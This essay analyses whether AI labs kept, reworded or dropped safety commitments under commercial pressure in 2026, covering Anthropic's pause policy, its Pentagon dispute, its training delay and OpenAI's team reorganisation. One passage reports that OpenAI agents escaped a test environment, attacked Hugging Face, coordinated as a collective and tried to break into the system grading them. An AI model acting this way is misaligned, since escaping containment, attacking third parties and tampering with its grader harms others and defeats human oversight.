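Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued in its new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes both.

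A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) illustrated this kind of reasoning with rough numbers. If the chance of a good outcome is 80 per cent when Anthropic moves fast and 60 per cent when a rival does so instead, Anthropic would lower the chance by 20 percentage points by stopping alone.

This leaves out the possibility that one lab's pause would make others slow down too. Suppose that a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90 per cent, and that a pause by Anthropic would bring one about with probability p. Pausing is then better than carrying on if

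0.9p + 0.6(1 − p) > 0.8,

which requires p to be more than two-thirds. Few people would put it that high, so on these numbers Anthropic was right to drop the promise. But if the chance of a good outcome under a rival is 75 per cent instead of 60, p only has to be more than one-third. The case against pausing alone therefore depends heavily on how much safer a lab thinks it is than its rivals, and people at every lab have reasons to think well of their own.

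Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. Kaplan says the difference was how fast AI had advanced, but that also made the promise much more likely to require a sacrifice. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concludes that the company has basically given up hard barriers to releasing models and will instead make whatever arguments seem reasonable to it. Mowshowitz still gives Anthropic credit for withdrawing the promise openly, since the alternative was to break it quietly later or change the policy just before a release. I agree, although openness doesn't replace the lost restraint.

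### The Pentagon's demand

In the same week, Anthropic refused to give up a different commitment. It had a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, but did not allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic permit every lawful use, and threatened to label it a supply chain risk if it did not. After Amodei refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth applied the label, which made it risky for defence contractors to use Claude as well.

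Even if the Pentagon had spent the whole $200 million in a year, the contract would have been only about 2 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025. The label was a much greater threat, because many large companies do some work for the Pentagon. Anthropic argued in court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. A loss of $2 billion would have been more than a fifth of its annualised revenue at the end of 2025, though a much smaller share of what it went on to earn.

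OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, and Sam Altman said the Pentagon had accepted similar limits. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance. Anthropic kept to its limits even though a competitor took the business it gave up, which is the situation Kaplan's argument describes.

A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in March, but the dispute was still unresolved at the start of June, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. The article suggested that reminders of Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to value its shares less. The commercial harm is hard to see in the sales figures, since annualised revenue grew about fivefold between the end of 2025 and May. Anthropic lost one customer but also gained some, as Claude reached the top of Apple's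 download chart after the refusal.

The refusal is the clearest case of an AI lab keeping a commitment at serious risk to its revenue. It differs from the promise to pause in a way that matters for safety, because Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon and go on building more powerful models as fast as before. A pause would have risked its position among the leading labs.

### OpenAI's preparedness team

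OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent one. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of that month, but a company spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improving AI all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

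Both accounts describe senior staff dividing the work by subject, and nobody seems to have lost a job. They disagree about whether a team still exists if its members work in different groups. Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the risks together.

The Hugging Face attack is a risk that doesn't fit within one subject. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the agents as acting like a devoted collective, sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to break into the system that graded them. A cybersecurity specialist would notice the hacking, but it is less clear who should have noticed the agents cooperating in ways nobody had asked for.

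Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the company had built research, safety and security more deeply into model development because the models' progress called for stronger safeguards. Constantin also reports that the company described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. Specialists who work beside the people building a model may spot problems earlier, but they may also find it harder to object because their colleagues, and perhaps their managers, are trying to finish the model on time.

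Saving money can't have been the main motive if everyone kept their jobs. Meta's decision to break up its Responsible AI team in 2023, when its revenue was growing quickly, was similar. OpenAI had already closed its AGI readiness, mission alignment and superalignment teams. Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team, resigned in 2024 and complained publicly that safety had come second to "shiny products". Any one of these decisions could be an ordinary reorganisation, but together they suggest that OpenAI finds it difficult to keep a separate safety team for more than a couple of years.

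Safety staff also left. According to 龙's summary, they included Josh Achiam, Johannes Heidecke and Chloé Bakalar, who led work on ethics. Dylan Scandinaro, the head of the preparedness team, stayed and moved to studying the safety of AI systems that improve themselves. One insider described the departures and the reorganisation as somewhat worrying.

Resignations are ambiguous evidence, though. OpenAI had reorganised itself nearly five times in 2026, and staff said they were exhausted. The company had also just bought back almost $7 billion of shares from employees, some of whom received more than $10 million each. People with that much money can afford to leave over a principle or because they are tired.

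### The listing OpenAI put off

In a September interview, Altman ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, giving safety as his reason. Estrada reports that he mentioned the work needed on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could cooperate. Days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

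The September alarm is unlikely to have caused the delay to the listing, because the Financial Times had reported in mid-August that it had been put back to 2027. That article was about departures, reorganisations and tired staff. Safety could still have been part of the reason, since the attack on Hugging Face happened in July.

Postponing the listing cost OpenAI a chance to raise money from the public, but it did not keep or break any particular safety promise. It would count in the company's favour if OpenAI used the extra time for safety work that a listing would have interrupted, but Altman did not commit to anything outsiders could check.

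### Anthropic before and after its listing

Amodei's September essay called on the whole industry to slow down, but committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, which was to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees so they could check whether it followed its safety practices. Limits on how fast AI advances would need agreement across the industry and, in some cases, help from governments. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic should not decide the pace when it was winning the race and preparing to list its shares. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models might not be the best sales pitch to investors.

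In October, Anthropic told investors much the same in its listing documents. Mowshowitz took this to mean that the company would accept the evaluators but would not slow down alone. He also thought Anthropic had played down in the documents both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

On 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, Anthropic did take some steps alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced several of them:

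- Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next model, from November to January. The aim was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment.
- It had paused the general release of new frontier models while its safeguards caught up, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reported.
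- For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment.

Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the essay also described moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

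### What six weeks is worth

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's claim that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median of two to three days and adds that the forecasting model probably understates this slightly. Each 14 days of delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by about one day at most. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. By January its researchers will presumably know how to train a better model than they could have trained in November,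 and they can run experiments on the waiting computers.

Both figures can be right, because Anthropic may lose much of its lead over its rivals while the world gains hardly any time. In that case, most of the benefit has to come from what Anthropic does during the six weeks, such as making its model weights harder to steal.

The 14-day wait could matter more. Lifland estimates that, if Anthropic kept it throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates a longer delay of 84 days, assuming six generations of models with a 14-day wait each and no progress during the waits, and is still appalled by how short it is.

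Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would postpone the same two milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months. Anthropic accepts 14 days on its own, between a sixth and a quarter of what it would accept if its competitors had to do the same. This fraction is a rough measure of how much competition weakens the commitment.

### Did it cost Anthropic anything?

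Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise added roughly $260 billion to the company's value. Share prices move for many reasons, and a company so new to the market may be especially volatile, but the rise makes it hard to describe the delay as a sacrifice by shareholders.

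Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to spend several weeks refining them anyway. Outsiders can't tell, but the evaluators Anthropic has let in could find out whether the next run was ready to start in November. The delay probably didn't reduce Anthropic's computing bill, since the company has to pay for most of its capacity whether it uses it or not, but it may have freed some computers to serve paying customers, which would offset part of the cost.

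The pause on general releases could be the most expensive of the three steps, because a finished model that the company can't sell widely earns little and customers can switch quickly to a rival's. The cost depends on how long the pause lasts. Anthropic took all three steps when it could best afford them, with money from the listing and growing sales, so they are weak evidence of what it would do in a slump.

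Critics describe Anthropic's record as mixed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) responds to Amodei's claim that the company has often given up revenue for its mission by saying that it sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic can be the best of the available labs and still fall short of what the situation requires. Lifland's group wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China.

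OpenAI has also moved towards limits that depend on competitors. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits to how far they advance their models until they can better understand and monitor them. The proposal would not restrict OpenAI until its rivals agreed. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls this a good idea but not as good as the alternatives, partly because companies could find ways to make a model look less capable on this measure than it is.

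### Companies that did run out of money

The evidence from AI companies in real financial trouble comes from smaller firms. Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, was spending far more than it earned by early 2024 and owed its computing suppliers about $100 million. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive that March after months of pressure from investors, although he said his shares carried a majority of the votes. The company laid off about a tenth of its staff in April. In June new investors put in about $80 million, and suppliers forgave much of the debt.

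In April 2024, during this period, Stability AI signed a set of principles for preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The promise was important, but it concerned material that is illegal in most countries, so refusing to sign would have made little commercial sense. The company has not published what happened to its spending on less visible safety work.

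Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In December it said that a buyer had won its platform at auction and the service would keep running. Families had sued it over the deaths of teenagers who had used the service, and in late 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. It lost some users as a result, when it could not easily spare them. But the lawsuits and public anger had made it expensive to carry on unchanged, so the restriction is better evidence of the effect of outside pressure than of the company's own commitment. American hospitals similarly kept providing emergency care after 2008 partly because the law required it.

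Neither company had a mission controller. Mostaque's resignation is the most relevant detail, because a founder with a majority of the votes still gave up running the company when its money ran out.

### Kept, reworded and dropped

| Commitment | Pressure | What happened | Cost to the company | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's limits on military use, 2026 | A customer's threats | Kept | A contract worth up to $200 million, with billions at risk | Amodei |
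| Anthropic's security standard, May 2025 | A release due in days | Reworded | None | Management and board |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, February 2026 | Rivals | Dropped and replaced with softer goals | None | Management and board |
| OpenAI's separate preparedness team, July 2026 | A planned listing and fast progress | Dropped in the newspaper's account, reorganised in OpenAI's | None known | Management |
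| Anthropic's delay and paused releases, November 2026 | Rivals | New, in force so far | At least six weeks, plus any lost sales | Amodei |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors, 2025 | Lawsuits | New | Some users | Management, under legal pressure |

Anthropic has been willing to lose revenue to keep a promise, but until November it was much less willing to fall behind its rivals. It still offers only a small part of the delay it thinks the law should require. The argument that a lab must not fall behind has the same weakness as Mozilla's claim that it had to cut jobs to protect its mission, since it can justify giving up almost anything except competing.

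The record fits some of the forecasts better than others. Anthropic listed its shares in November without the Long-Term Benefit Trust giving up its right to choose directors, as I would expect from a solvent company. I also predicted that a lab in a slump would keep its published policy and quietly give outside testers less time or access. OpenAI's reorganisation resembles that pattern, because the company had not named the person in charge until the Financial Times published its story. Anthropic instead rewrote its policy in public and then gave outsiders more access. For Anthropic in a slump, I would now put the probability of that forecast at about 50 per cent instead of 60.

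Neither Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust nor the OpenAI Foundation publicly started, blocked or reversed a decision in any of these episodes. Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force in 2025, the board approved changes after consulting the trust, so the trustees may have had some influence over version 3.0 that outsiders can't see. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, but that power doesn't cover reorganising a team. Novo Nordisk's foundation, by contrast, intervened publicly within about a year of the company's shares starting to fall.

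Outside parties have been more forceful. The Pentagon tried to remove Anthropic's limits, and a judge stopped it. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models, which neither the trust nor the founders could have prevented. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) calls the withdrawal a White House shutdown.

The trust may have a chance to act in January 2027. Amodei has said that Anthropic will wait longer if security and alignment are not good enough by then, but he has not said who will judge. If management decides, any further delay will depend on the same people who dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic will find it harder to resume just because a rival has released something better if the trustees hear directly from the embedded evaluators and publish their own view before training starts.
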